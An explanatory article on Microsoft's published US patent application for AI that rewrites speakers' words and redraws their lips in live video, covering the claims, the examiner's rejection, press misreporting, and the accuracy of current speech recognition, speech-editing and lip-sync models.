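# Microsoft's patent application for AI that changes speakers' words and lip movements in live broadcasts

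## What Microsoft filed and where the application stands

On 29 October 2026 the United States Patent and Trademark Office published a Microsoft patent application for software that would change a speaker's words during a live broadcast. An AI agent would listen to the live sound and pick out words to change, using a stored profile of the viewer that includes facts such as age, languages and location. A generative AI system would then produce the replacement speech, redraw the speaker's mouth to match, and adjust the sound and picture before and after the new word to hide the edit. The viewer would get the altered version a few seconds behind the event, on a phone, a tablet or augmented reality (AR) glasses, which lay computer images over what the wearer sees. Microsoft has not announced a product that does this, and the patent office has not granted the patent.

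### The document and its dates

Microsoft filed application US 2026/0341309 A1, *Near Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Enhancement of Video or Augmented Reality Presentations of Live Events* (2026), on 29 April 2025, according to the copy on the legal-information site Justia. Most of the other details come from Patentlyze's *Microsoft Files Patent to Rewrite What Speakers Say in Live Video* (2026), an article on a site that tracks technology companies' filings and that brought this one to the press's attention. The applicant is Microsoft Technology Licensing, LLC, the subsidiary that holds most of Microsoft's patents, and the inventors are David Callaghan and Dinesh Kumar. The document has 11 drawings and 20 claims, the numbered sentences at the end that define what the applicant wants exclusive rights to.

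In a patent application, the applicant describes an invention and asks the patent office for the exclusive right to it. An examiner then decides whether the law allows this. Until the office grants the patent, the applicant cannot use the application to stop anyone else from doing anything. If Microsoft gets the patent, it could stop others in the United States from making, using or selling what the claims cover, normally until 20 years after the filing date, in this case April 2045. The patent would not require Microsoft to build the system, or allow it to run the system where another law forbids it.

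Microsoft's document is at the A1 stage. The office puts A1 at the end of an application's number when it first publishes the application, and B1 or B2 at the end of a granted patent's number. Disney's patent *Augmented reality enhancement of moving images* (2025), by Goldberg, Christiansen and colleagues, went through both stages. Disney filed the application on 15 August 2022, and the office published it as an A1 document on 15 February 2024 and granted the patent as US 12,322,006 B2 on 3 June 2025.

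Microsoft's application, like Disney's, came out exactly 18 months after filing. US law sets that interval for most applications, counting from the earliest filing date that the applicant relies on (an applicant that will not seek protection abroad can ask the patent office not to publish). Before Congress changed the rule in 1999, the office kept applications secret until it granted them, and a company could spend years building something and then find that a rival's new patent covered it. Publication at 18 months gives competitors a warning. Because the law sets the date, it reveals nothing about the applicant's plans. IPqwery's *Microsoft Corporation*, a running list of the company's filings, shows that several other applications Microsoft filed between 17 and 22 April 2025 came out together on 22 October 2026, one week before this one.

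### What Microsoft claims

Most of a patent application is a description of the problem, the invention and as many variants of it as the applicant finds useful. Microsoft's description begins by criticising existing recording methods for following what it calls an "exact copy" model, which leaves in a speaker's filler words ("um", "you know") and pet phrases unless a skilled technician removes them with specialised tools.

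It then describes two versions of a remedy. The first works after the event. The software finds the words to change, rewrites any script or transcript, alters the audio to match the new script, and then alters the video to match the new audio. In this version, the profile describes an intended audience. The second version works on a live feed, without a script, and adapts it to a single user. According to Patentlyze, the claims concern the live version, which is also the one that made the news.

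An applicant can describe something without claiming it, and only the claims would give Microsoft rights. Microsoft warns in its summary that readers should not use the summary to work out the scope of what it claims. The 20 claims, each a numbered sentence, define what the company could one day own. An independent claim stands alone, while a dependent claim includes everything in another claim and adds a further condition. That condition makes it narrower, because a person infringes a claim only by doing everything in it. Applicants write dependent claims largely so that a narrower claim may survive if the examiner or a court finds the broad one too broad.

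Claim 1 is an independent claim that covers changing a speaker's words in a live feed. The part that Patentlyze quotes is narrower than the abstract, which most reports drew on. In the abstract, the software selects words using a set of parameters "and/or" a user's profile. In the quoted part of claim 1, it uses both and selects the words "using the AI agent", which the summary includes only in some cases. On that wording, the personal tailoring that alarmed many readers is part of what Microsoft says it invented, and a broadcaster that applied one list of forbidden words to its whole audience, without user profiles, would fall outside claim 1.

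A second independent claim covers translating speech when its language is not in the viewer's profile. One dependent claim adds the condition that the system keeps the original recording, referred to as "ground truth". TechSpot's *Microsoft patent filing describes AI that rewrites what people say in livestreams* ties that condition to the translation claim and contrasts it with claim 1. Whichever claim the condition attaches to, a system could fall under claim 1 without keeping the original. Reports on the filing also mention a claim on making shorter summary videos.

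### The July 2026 rejection

Patentlyze reports that as of 29 July 2026, three months before publication, an examiner had rejected the original claims on first review and Microsoft could respond. Patentlyze rightly calls this routine. Applicants usually start with claims about as broad as they think they can defend, the examiner objects, and the two sides negotiate.

In a first review, the examiner compares the claims with earlier patents, articles and products, which patent lawyers call prior art. The invention must be of a kind that patents can cover, which rules out abstract ideas on their own, and it must be new and not obvious. Many applications that combine familiar parts fail the last test. An applicant gets no patent if the invention as a whole would have been obvious, before the filing date, to a person of ordinary skill in the field. Examiners copy this rule into their rejections,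 and Prosecution Insights, a commercial site that compiles records of patent examinations, reproduces it from one of them. Even when no single earlier document contains the whole invention, an examiner can reject it as obvious by combining two or three that contain its pieces.

Journalists have not reported which of these grounds the examiner used against Microsoft, or which earlier patents the examiner cited. Examiners have rejected similar applications. In one file at Prosecution Insights, the applicant claimed a way of removing filler words and adding audio and video transitions where they had been. The applicant amended the claims and argued against a rejection in October 2025, but the examiner rejected them again over earlier work. In another file at Prosecution Insights, the applicant wanted to replace corrupted audio with synthesized speech while a screen showed the speaker's mouth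 forming the same words. The examiner rejected all 20 claims as an abstract idea.

Neither case is Microsoft's, but the first, which removes a word and then smooths the sound and picture around the gap, overlaps a good deal with Microsoft's application. Microsoft adds the replacement speech, the viewer profile and delivery within seconds, so the argument may well depend on whether those additions were obvious in April 2025.

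In response, Microsoft can argue that the examiner misread the claims or the prior art. It can also amend, cancel or add claims, or ask for an interview with the examiner to find out what wording would pass. One obvious move would be to add a condition from a dependent claim, such as keeping the original recording, to claim 1. Microsoft cannot add material that was not in the application on the day it filed. This is one reason descriptions list so many variants, since the applicant can later narrow the claims to one of them.

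An applicant usually has three months to reply to a rejection and can extend this to six by paying fees. If the patent office sent the rejection on 29 July 2026, the first period ended on 29 October, which was also the day the application was published, and the last possible date for a reply is 29 January 2027. The application would lapse if Microsoft did not reply by then. No reply had been reported by early December 2026. The patent office opens its file on an application to the public once it has published the application, so the rejection and any reply should be available there.

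If the examiner rejects the amended claims too, the second rejection is normally called "final", but the applicant can still pay for another round, appeal to a board within the patent office, or file a follow-up application with different claims. One such applicant, the media-technology company Adeia Guides, had reached its fourth round of rejection by April 2026, a little over two years after filing, according to Prosecution Insights' *Systems and Methods for Associating Context to Subtitles During Live Events*.

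Based on the available figures, Microsoft's application has a somewhat better than even chance of becoming a patent. It is with Art Unit 2481, a group of examiners in the patent office's Technology Center 2400. Prosecution Insights puts the center's average grant rate at about 58%. The site's *Systems and Methods for Providing Video Enhancement for Sporting Events* covers an examiner in another group of the same center, who had granted 295 of 494 resolved cases, or 60%. The examiner in the Adeia case had granted 446 of 654, or 68%.

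That number is only a rough guide for Microsoft's case, and is probably slightly too high. It covers all finished cases, including those an examiner allowed at the first look, so the rate among applications that were initially rejected must be lower. It also counts a patent as granted no matter how much the applicant gave up to get it. Grant rates also vary by examiner. An examiner in a different technology center initially rejected another Microsoft application, on personalised speech in audio enhancement, for obviousness. That examiner had granted only 10 of 23 resolved cases, according to Prosecution Insights' *Generation of a Personalized Speech Representation Within an Audio Enhancement Model*.

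Of the two examiners in Technology Center 2400, one took three years and three months on average to finish a case, and the other took four years and three months. At that pace, Microsoft's application would end between the summer of 2028 and the summer of 2029, though Disney got its patent in under three years.

### What the press got wrong, and what a filing shows

*Microsoft Patents an AI That Can Literally Put Words in People's Mouths* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), an article on the technology site Futurism, set the tone for much of the coverage. Its headline is wrong because Microsoft has only applied for a patent and has so far received a rejection. Its first sentence, which says Microsoft "just filed a patent for an AI product", is also wrong on two points. Microsoft filed in April 2025, a year and a half before the article, and the application describes an invention but doesn't announce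 a product.

Other outlets repeated parts of this. The Chinese news site Huanqiu (环球网) cited Futurism in *直播不再真实？* (2026) and said Microsoft had applied "recently". TechSpot dated the filing to late October, which was when the application was published. El Khyat's *Microsoft's new AI patent could put words in your mouth. Literally* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's AI Patent Could Put Words in Your Mouth Mid-Sentence* (2026) both use "AI patent" in the headline but correctly refer to a patent application in the text.

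People often call a patent application a patent as shorthand, and specialists do it too. *Cool AI Patents of the Month* (2026), in the patent lawyers' trade publication IPWatchdog, introduces "two patents", but the first is a published application. Justia lists the Microsoft application as "issued" on 29 October in its page title, though people in the field normally use that word only for granted patents. The shorthand does little harm among readers who understand it, but here it led a general audience to think that the US government had just approved something.

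The wrong date also matters because it makes the application look like a sign of what Microsoft wanted in the autumn of 2026, when it is evidence of what the company thought worth protecting in the spring of 2025. Plans can change in 18 months, and the application would have been published whether or not Microsoft had since assigned a team to the idea.

Even for April 2025, the evidence is fairly weak. An applicant does not have to build an invention before filing, but does have to describe it well enough that a skilled person could make it. A company may want a patent to license it, to bargain with competitors, or to keep a rival from patenting the same thing first. Large companies also file in bulk. Before the end of October 2026, IPqwery had 223 new entries for Microsoft that month, including trademarks, on subjects as different as firmware updates and the stresses in glass that stores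 data. Most of these will never reach customers in a recognisable form.

TechSpot concedes that patents do not always become products but argues that frequent filings by Microsoft, Sony and others show strong interest in editing content with AI in real time. The argument has some merit, since a series of related filings costs money and is better evidence of interest than a single filing. But TechSpot's other examples mostly involve video games, such as software that predicts the next frame or rewrites a game's code to suit the player, so they are weak evidence of interest in changing what a real person said.

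Microsoft already holds a more closely related patent. Verdict's *Microsoft gets grant for automated communication session assistant for media customization settings* describes a system that monitors a communication session for "media events" and takes corrective action according to the participants' profiles. Microsoft had therefore already considered the idea of adjusting live media to the person receiving it worth patenting. This is reasonable evidence of a continuing interest, but not of a product that rewrites speech.

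## How the system chooses which words to change

In the part of claim 1 that Patentlyze prints, the AI agent scans the live audio and picks out the words to modify "from a plurality of spoken words". It chooses them using the viewer profile and "a first set of parameters", which are general rules such as removing filler words. In patent language, "a plurality" means two or more, and "first" only distinguishes this set from any other mentioned later.

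The quoted wording does not specify who sets the parameters or how the profile affects the choice. Patentlyze's paraphrase of the step, applying "custom viewer rules", suggests that viewers write the rules, but a broadcaster or Microsoft could also write them. The profile could consist entirely of facts that the viewer never meant as instructions.

### Which words it could change

The fragment of claim 1 doesn't limit the kind of word either. Microsoft lists candidates elsewhere in the application, and Harrison Dupré quotes much of the list. It includes filler words such as "um" and "ah", stutters and other speech impediments, colloquial terms such as "y'all" and "bite the bullet", and a speaker's "personal words or phrases", including "coined terms". It also includes words that the speaker mumbled, mispronounced, misused or misspoke, and "offensive words, insensitive words, or inappropriate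 words".

In *Microsoft files patent for AI that can rewrite what people say*, a second-hand account on an investment blog, Mark (2026) adds "gonna" and "ain't" to the colloquial terms. Mark also lists changes that don't involve words, such as removing background noise, audio feedback and long pauses, or switching camera angles to draw attention away from the speaker. Microsoft already uses AI to suppress background noise and cancel echo in Teams, its meeting software.

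Some items on the list would take much more information to detect than others. The software could find "um" by its sound, and "gonna" with a fixed list that pairs it with "going to". "You know" is harder because it is a filler in "it was, you know, late" but an ordinary verb phrase in "you know the answer". For a misspoken word, the software has to infer what the speaker meant. Someone who says "Tuesday" but means "Thursday" pronounces "Tuesday" correctly, so the sound doesn't reveal the mistake.

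Removing coined terms is strange. A viewer may not know a word the speaker made up, but a lecturer introducing a new term probably wants the audience to learn it. The "insensitive" and "inappropriate" categories are even harder, because people disagree about which words belong in them and the answer depends on who is listening. The profile would presumably matter most for these two categories.

### Where the replacements come from

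The software can simply cut some words, such as "um", and replace others with a standard equivalent. For the rest, Microsoft mentions an "internet search", and Mark reports that the system could search the internet or databases for information about the subject under discussion. According to Mark, it could also correct errors and outdated information.

The live version does not need a script, but Mark reports that it could compare the speech with a script if one exists. That would help it detect misspoken words. If the script of an awards show has "Thursday" and the presenter says "Tuesday", the mismatch is good evidence of a slip. A mismatch is much weaker evidence when a politician is giving a prepared speech, because politicians often depart from the text on purpose.

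Patentlyze reports that Microsoft also raises the possibility of instant fact-checking. TechSpot writes only that claim 1 could support it. These accounts are compatible because, although the printed fragment does not mention facts, a wrong figure is a spoken word, and one of the parameters could be a rule about wrong figures.

To check a figure, the software would have to recognize that the speaker had made a factual statement, turn it into a search query, find a reliable source and decide whether the source's figure measured the same thing as the speaker's. It would have only a few seconds to do this in near real time. Current language models can do each of these steps, often well. But a search can return several figures on the same subject, such as a project's budget and its final cost, or last year's unemployment rate and this year's.

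This problem is worse at live events, where news often first comes out. Suppose a central bank governor announces that the interest rate is now 4%, while every page on the web still gives 4.25%. Software that corrected speakers to match the web would replace the new rate with the old one. A designer could instruct the system to leave announcements alone, but the system would then have to recognise them. A human fact-checker who made the same mistake would publish a wrong note beside the speech, whereas this system would make the governor appear to say the wrong number.

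### What the viewer profile may hold

Patentlyze and TechSpot both list the viewer's age, languages and location as part of the profile. Mark also lists ethnicity, cultural background, religion, education level, and samples of speech and video.

The longer list is plausible but rests on weaker evidence. Mark links to the copy of the application on Justia and to reports on the technology sites TechPowerUp and Tbreak, but does not quote the passage that names these traits. Patentlyze introduces its shorter list with "things like", which leaves room for other traits. Mark writes only that profiles "could contain" the additional traits, and does not say that they appear in the claims. If they appear only in the description, Microsoft may have mentioned them just for completeness.

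The samples are the oddest item. A sample of the viewer's voice might reveal a language or an accent, but it would help very little in deciding which of somebody else's words to remove. Samples of the speaker's face and voice have an obvious use in the version of the system that works after an event, which Mark also describes, because it could use them to generate new footage.

How much this should worry a viewer depends on whether the profile contains settings or traits. A setting is something the viewer chooses, like the profanity filter for live captions in Teams. In mid-2026, Microsoft (2026) began changing that filter's default from on to off so that captions would more accurately reflect what people said. Users can switch it on or off at any time, and a person who turns it on knows what it will do.

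A viewer's trait, such as age, doesn't specify which words to change. Somebody has to supply a rule that connects the trait to words, such as "remove swearing for viewers under 13", or a language model has to infer one from patterns in its training text. The viewer may have entered the trait without knowing about the rule. Patentlyze describes a profile "you set up" and words "you would rather not hear", which suggests that viewers choose settings, but its examples are all traits. The wording of claim 1 covers both profiles made of settings and profiles made of traits.

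Some traits are more reliable guides than others to which words the system should change. A viewer who lists English and French probably wants a Japanese speech translated, although someone learning Japanese may not. Film ratings and broadcasting rules have long used age, so a designer could borrow their standards. There are no comparable standards for religion or ethnicity. Two members of the same church can disagree about which words are offensive, so a model that guesses from their religion applies a stereotype to at least one of them. EU data protection law also treats religion and ethnic origin as special categories of data, which a company may process only with explicit consent or under another listed exception.

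Microsoft could avoid most of these problems by giving viewers a settings page with switches for swearing, slang, fillers and so on. This would allow nearly all the same changes with much less guessing, so the more sensitive traits seem to add little.

### One sentence for two viewers

In an invented example, a speaker at a public meeting says, "Um, y'all, this damn bridge cost fifty million dollars." The bridge actually cost fifteen million. Under the parameters, the AI agent removes fillers, replaces colloquial terms that are unusual where the viewer lives, removes swear words for children, and corrects wrong figures. The two viewers, both English speakers, are a nine-year-old who lives in Leeds, England, and a 45-year-old who lives in Houston, Texas.

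| Spoken word | Nine-year-old in Leeds | 45-year-old in Houston |
|---|---|---|
| "Um" | Remove | Remove |
| "y'all" | Replace with "everyone" | Keep |
| "damn" | Remove | Keep |
| "fifty" | Replace with "fifteen" | Replace with "fifteen" |

The child gets "Everyone, this bridge cost fifteen million dollars." The adult gets "Y'all, this damn bridge cost fifteen million dollars."

The system handles "um" and "fifty" the same way for both viewers because the rules for those words don't use the profile. It uses location to decide whether to change "y'all" and age to decide whether to change "damn". Neither viewer requested these changes. The agent would remove "damn" for the adult if the adult switched on a profanity filter. Even without the filter, it might remove the word if the adult's profile listed a religion, on the guess that believers dislike it. The location rule is also a guess, since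 the viewer in Houston may have moved there from London a month ago and find "y'all" as foreign as the child does.

### From sound to marked words

An engineer could build this step from a streaming speech recogniser, which turns speech into text as the person talks, and a language model that applies the rules to that text. Microsoft Teams already uses such a recogniser to caption meetings live.

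The recogniser receives the sound as a stream of numbers, typically 16,000 a second for speech. It cuts the stream into overlapping slices, usually about 25 milliseconds long, and a neural network estimates which words best fit the slices so far. Since it can't wait for the end of the speech, it produces a provisional transcript and revises it as more sound arrives. AI Engineer's *voice ai*, a guide to building voice systems, treats partial words as "revisable evidence". After the first syllable of "fifty", for example, the word could still be "fifty", "fifteen" or "fifth". An agent that acted on the first guess would sometimes edit a word that the recogniser later changed. Waiting for a few more words prevents many of these mistakes but lengthens the delay.

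The recogniser also has to give each word a timestamp for when it starts and ends. If "damn" runs from 1.32 to 1.58 seconds in a 30-frame-per-second broadcast, the speaker's mouth forms the word over about eight frames, and the generative AI system needs the timestamp to find them. If the timestamp is wrong by a tenth of a second, the system misses three of those frames. The viewer might then hear the start of the swear word, or lose the end of the word before it.

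The language model receives the transcript with its words numbered, together with the parameters and the profile. It returns a list of edits, such as "word 4: remove". A language model suits this task better than a fixed list because it can use the rest of the sentence, for instance to distinguish the two uses of "you know". It also needs a standard of certainty for marking a word. In an older Microsoft patent on censoring speech, quoted by The Escapist, software alters a word once the probability of a match passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the intended words but also causes more unnecessary edits.

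Developers train many speech recognisers on transcripts with the filler words removed, so the recognisers tend to leave out "um". This is convenient for captions, but a system that cuts an "um" from the audio needs the exact time it occurred. Microsoft would need a recogniser trained on transcripts that include every hesitation.

### How recognition errors become wrong edits

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate. They compare the transcript with what the person said and count the words that the recogniser replaced with something else (S), left out (D, for deletions) or added (I, for insertions). They then divide by the number of words spoken (N):

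WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose the recogniser turns the speaker's sentence into "Y'all, this dam bridge cost fifteen million dollars." It has left out "um" and replaced two words. That is three errors in nine words, an error rate of 33%.

All three errors affect the edits. The "um" stays in because it is missing from the transcript. The recogniser writes "damn" as "dam", which sounds the same, so the child hears the swear word. The wrong figure also stays in. The transcript says "fifteen", and the bridge did cost fifteen million, so the agent leaves the audio alone and the viewer still hears "fifty". The recogniser can also make the opposite mistake with "dam". If an engineer talks about "this dam bridge", meaning one that crosses a dam, and the recogniser writes "damn", the child's version loses a harmless word that the sentence needs.

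Recognisers do much better than 33% on most speech. In 2025 Nvidia reported an average word error rate of 5.63% for its Canary-Qwen model across a standard group of English tests. The rate ranged from under 2% on clearly read audiobooks to about 10% on recorded meetings, which are closer to the events that Microsoft has in mind. Canary-Qwen works on recordings. *Streaming Sequence-to-Sequence Learning with Delayed Streams Modeling* (Zeghidour, Kharitonov, Orsini and colleagues, 2025) describes a recogniser for live speech, from the Paris laboratory Kyutai, that runs about 2.5 seconds behind the speaker. Its average error rate was a little over 6%, so a live system can be nearly as accurate if it can wait a couple of seconds. These tests are a poor guide to how well recognisers handle filler words, because testers normally delete "um" and "uh" from both the recogniser's transcript and the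 correct one before comparing them.

At 150 words a minute, an error rate of 10% means 15 wrong words every minute. Most of them would do no harm here, because no rule applies to them. The errors that matter are those that create or hide a word on the list, and when such words are rare, even a few false alarms make up a large share of the edits. Take an hour's talk of 9,000 words with three swear words in it. If the recogniser gets all three right but turns one in every 3,000 of the other words into a swear word, the agent will make six edits and half of them will be wrong. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

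Error rates also differ between speakers. Koenecke, Nam, Lake and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average error rate was 35% for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers. Microsoft's system had the lowest error rates, at 27% and 15%, but the relative gap was similar. The researchers traced the gap mainly to how the systems handled the sounds of African American speech. Recognisers have improved a great deal since 2020, so these rates are out of date and the gap may be smaller now. Terms on Microsoft's list such as "y'all" and "ain't" are common in African American and Southern speech, so these speakers would get more edits. If some of the gap in error rates remains, Black speakers would probably get more wrong edits as well.

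People who stutter have a similar problem. Lea, Huang, Narain and colleagues (2023), in *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, collected recordings from 91 people who stutter and ran them through a consumer speech recogniser, which got 25.4% of words wrong. Adjusting the system for stuttered speech reduced the error rate to 9.9%, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from how developers build and tune recognisers. But the recordings were voice commands and dictation, which are easier to recognise than an unscripted speech in a noisy hall.

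Some speech recognisers also produce text that matches nothing in the audio. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi, Mei and colleagues (2024) found whole invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of transcripts from OpenAI's Whisper. This happened more often with speakers who have aphasia, a language disorder that tends to make people pause for longer. In Microsoft's system, the agent could mark an invented phrase as offensive and order an edit to a stretch of silence.

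Much of Microsoft's list therefore consists of the words a recogniser is most likely to get wrong, those that are mumbled, mispronounced or stuttered. A low probability for every candidate word is a fair sign that the speaker mumbled, so it could help to find these words. But it also means that the software has not reliably identified the word and has little basis for choosing a clearer version. The safest rule would be to leave such words unchanged unless a script or the rest of the sentence makes clear what was said, but many mumbled words would then go uncorrected.

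## How new speech and mouth movements are made

In claim 1, the generative AI system acts after the AI agent has marked the words. According to Patentlyze, it replaces those words in both the audio and the video, and alters the material on either side of each replacement, which forms the transition. Harrison Dupré quotes the phrase "smooth transitions" from the application, and TechSpot says the system adjusts the lips in the frames in between.

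All three accounts describe a result, but none mentions a particular model, a training method or a test of how smooth a join has to be. Microsoft may be relying on existing technology for the method, and by April 2025 a skilled person had plenty of it to build on. VoiceCraft, which edits recorded speech, and LatentSync, which redraws mouths to match new audio, both came out in 2024. These models make Microsoft's system easier to build, but they probably also weaken the case that the replacement step is an invention.

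The system needs transitions around a cut. In the bridge example, the child's version drops "damn" from "this damn bridge". The speaker's lips are apart at the end of "this", close at the end of "damn" and stay closed for the start of "bridge". If the system simply cut "damn", the lips would go from open to closed between one frame and the next. The speaker's pitch and loudness would also jump, because they change during the missing word, and in a large hall the echo of "damn" would remain under "bridge". The system therefore has to regenerate a few frames and a fraction of a second of sound on each side of the cut.

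### Making a new word in the speaker's voice

Current speech-editing models replace a word by generating new speech. They treat the old word as a gap and fill it with speech that fits both the new text and the sound on either side, a method researchers call infilling. A sound editor can also look for the new word elsewhere in the recording or ask the speaker to record it again, but neither is possible during a live speech.

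Descript, whose software lets people edit a recording by editing its transcript, sells a system of this kind. Vaidya, Bendel and colleagues explain how it works in *The research behind Descript's seamless video edits*. One network compresses each second of sound into a few dozen sets of numbers. The software replaces the sets that cover the unwanted word with random noise, and a second network turns the noise into speech in a handful of steps. The second network takes the voice, delivery and room acoustics from the surrounding sound, and the words from the new transcript. It needs only about five seconds of nearby audio, so a speaker doesn't have to provide samples in advance. Atlassian's *Speech Editing at Loom* describes another commercial use, in which a person records a video once and the software inserts different names in that person's voice.

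Neither company gives error rates, but *Edit Content, Preserve Acoustics* (Ren, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reports detailed results for a research model. The software converts a recording into a string of tokens, which are codes for short pieces of speech. The tokens carry the words and rough rhythm, and a later stage adds most of the sound of the voice and the room. To make an edit, the software removes the tokens for the part being replaced. A language model receives the text of the new sentence, the tokens from before the gap and the tokens from after it, in that order, then predicts the missing tokens in sequence. Language models predict each token from the ones they have already received, so this unusual order lets the model take account of how the sentence continues. A separate model then turns the tokens into sound.

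Ren and colleagues first trained the language model to fill gaps in about 50,000 hours of English audiobooks. They then had it produce eight versions of each edit and adjusted it to favour the highest-scoring ones. A version scored well if a text-to-speech model rated its tokens as likely and a speech recogniser transcribed it correctly. It scored zero if the word error rate was above 20%, or if the new stretch was more than 20% too long or too short. Without such checks, the model could have scored highly by producing silence or repeating itself.

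The researchers ran a speech recogniser over the edited sentences and compared its transcript with the intended text. The word error rate was 4.1% to 4.4% when the model replaced words, 4.5% to 5.0% when it inserted them and 6.9% when it deleted them. VoiceCraft's error rates were 12% to 13% for replacements and 17% to 18% for deletions. Surprisingly, deletion was the hardest edit for both models, although it is the simplest for a person cutting tape. Ren and colleagues explain that older models like VoiceCraft often keep generating speech past the point where they should stop.

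The recogniser made some of these errors itself, so the rates probably make the edited speech look a little worse than it is. The rates also cover the whole sentence, so they don't show how often the new word itself was wrong.

Fifteen listeners rated the naturalness of 90 samples from 1 to 5. The model's samples averaged between 3.9 and 4.0, and VoiceCraft's between 3.3 and 3.6. The researchers did not report a rating for unedited recordings, so it's unclear how far the model's output is from real speech. It is also easier for edited speech to get a good naturalness rating than to fool listeners who are trying to spot an edit.

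The error rate was 3.2% when the researchers removed half a second of speech and rose only to 4.2% when they removed two and a half seconds. Most of the edits on Microsoft's list involve one or two words, so they fall at the short end of this range, where the error rate was lower.

### Redrawing the mouth

Lip resynchronization applies the same idea to video. *EditYourself* (Flynn, Paier and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds the lower part of the speaker's face and fills that area with noise, leaving the rest of the frame unchanged. A network then removes the noise in 40 steps, using the new audio to determine the shape of the lips.

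The network learns to do this from ordinary footage of people talking. For each training clip, the software mixes the real mouth region x with random noise n, in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

x_t = (1 − t)x + tn

The mixture combines x, a compressed version of the video rather than its pixels, with noise, n. At t = 0 the mixture is the real mouth, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives the mixture and the sound, and learns to predict n − x, the direction from the mouth to the noise. To draw a new mouth, the software starts from pure noise and moves in small steps in the opposite direction.

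A network trained like this can learn to ignore the sound if the mixture contains too little noise, because enough of the real mouth shows through for it to fill in the rest. Flynn and colleagues therefore trained theirs mostly on very noisy mixtures, with t between 0.60 and 0.98 in 90% of cases. *Video Regenerate*, by He, Bendel and colleagues, describes a related problem with Descript's network, which also receives earlier frames and a few reference frames of the speaker. The network tended to copy a plausible mouth from these frames. The researchers fixed this by frequently withholding the frames during training, which forced the network to use the audio.

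The reference frames are still necessary because sound carries no information about a person's teeth, skin or beard. When Flynn and colleagues left them out, a beard had visibly appeared on the speaker in one test clip after 72 frames, or about two and a half seconds at 30 frames a second. A one-word edit is much shorter, so the problem would mainly affect translation and other long changes.

### From the Obama video to VASA-1

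Early systems had to be trained separately for each person. In 2017, Suwajanakorn, Seitz and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, at the University of Washington, trained a network on many hours of Barack Obama's weekly video addresses. The network turned recordings of his voice into mouth shapes, which the researchers' software then added to footage of him from another occasion.

Two years later, Fried and colleagues described software in *Text-based Editing of Talking-head Video* that let a user change words in a transcript. It searched existing footage of the speaker for mouth movements that matched the new sounds, joined them and rendered the result as video. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2025) note in *FacEDiT* that methods of this generation often needed footage of each speaker or separate training for them. A broadcaster could prepare this in advance for a president, but not for an unexpected speaker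 at a public meeting.

Wav2Lip, from 2020, works on faces it has never processed. *EfficientSync* (2026) credits it with helping to establish the approach of covering the mouth region and filling it in. During training, a second network checked whether the lips matched the sound, and its feedback trained the first network to generate lips that matched. Many later systems use some version of this method.

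An older Microsoft patent covers matching the lips of a sketched face to a voice, reusing stretches of training video to reduce jumps from one face to the next. Microsoft's best-known system for making talking faces is VASA-1, which Microsoft Research Asia presented in April 2024 and which needs only a single photo and an audio clip. The Decoder explains that one part of the system extracts the person's identity and appearance from the photo, and another generates face and head movements. Tom's Guide's *Cool or creepy* gives its output as 512 by 512 pixels at 45 frames a second.

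Microsoft did not release VASA-1. AFP's *Microsoft teases lifelike avatar AI tech* quotes the researchers as opposing misleading content about real people and ruling out a release "until we are certain that the technology will be used responsibly". A year later, Microsoft filed a patent application for a system that changes what real people say in live video. The filing was consistent with the researchers' statement, because Microsoft released nothing. But the researchers worried that someone would use VASA-1 to impersonate a real person, and that risk applies at least as much to the system in the application.

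VASA-1 would be a poor choice for building that system because it invents the head movements and expressions, whereas an edited broadcast has to keep everything the speaker did except for the mouth movements. LPM 1.0, a newer model that generates talking video in real time, would also be a poor choice. Users can't yet control it with an input video, according to The Decoder's *New AI model generates 45 minute lip synced video from one photo*.

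### How good current systems are

Researchers usually measure synchronization with SyncNet, a pair of networks that Chung and Zisserman published in 2016. One network turns a fifth of a second of mouth movement into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for the sound. Chung and Zisserman trained the pair so that the two lists are close together when the sound and picture match. The distance between them is called Sync-D, and lower is better. The confidence score, Sync-C, depends on how much that distance grows when the sound is shifted earlier or later:

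Sync-C = median distance over all shifts − smallest distance

A higher Sync-C means that one alignment clearly fits better than the others. A common measure of image quality is the Fréchet video distance (FVD), which compares statistics of the edited videos with those of real ones. A lower FVD is also better. Researchers can also compare the redrawn frames with the originals pixel by pixel, but only if the model redraws the mouth for words the speaker really said, because there is no correct picture for a new word.

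In *VidDub*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a range of systems both ways on a standard set of talking-head videos. The table gives some of the systems' Sync-C scores.

| System | Original speech | Replacement speech |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited video | 8.72 | 1.28 |
| Wav2Lip | 9.18 | 8.78 |
| MuseTalk 1.5 | 8.47 | 7.12 |
| LatentSync 1.6 | 9.36 | 8.16 |
| X-Dub | 7.79 | 5.03 |
| VidDub (48-step version) | 10.40 | 10.16 |

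The unedited video scores 1.28 with somebody else's speech, so SyncNet is good at detecting a mismatch. It is much less useful for comparing good systems, because three of the five score higher than real footage with its own sound, and that can't mean their mouth movements are more realistic. These models probably draw unusually clear mouth shapes, since several of them, including VidDub, were trained using a similar network to score their output. Wav2Lip's lips move at the right time, and it has the second-highest score in the right-hand column, but its picture is worse than MuseTalk's, with an FVD of 130 against 40.

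All five systems lose some synchronization when the speech is replaced, and X-Dub loses the most. Liu and colleagues blame the usual training method, in which a model learns to reproduce a real video from the video's own soundtrack. Nobody has footage of the same person making the same head movements while saying something else, so the model is rarely trained to match a video to different speech. In the last part of VidDub's training, the researchers replaced the speech in 30% of the clips with another person's. For those clips, they stopped penalising the model for departing from the original mouth movements and relied on the judging network instead. Changing the penalty raised Sync-C for replacement speech by 0.83.

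Commercial systems are close to the best research models. Flynn and colleagues, who work mostly at the video company Pipio AI, compared theirs with five commercial products. On videos with their original speech, EditYourself had a Sync-C of 7.50 and an FVD of 109, and the best product, Sync.so's V2 Pro, had 7.43 and 110. With replacement speech, EditYourself scored 7.36 and LatentSync 6.90. (LatentSync's score is lower here than in the table because Flynn and colleagues used different videos, and scores from different test sets are not comparable.)

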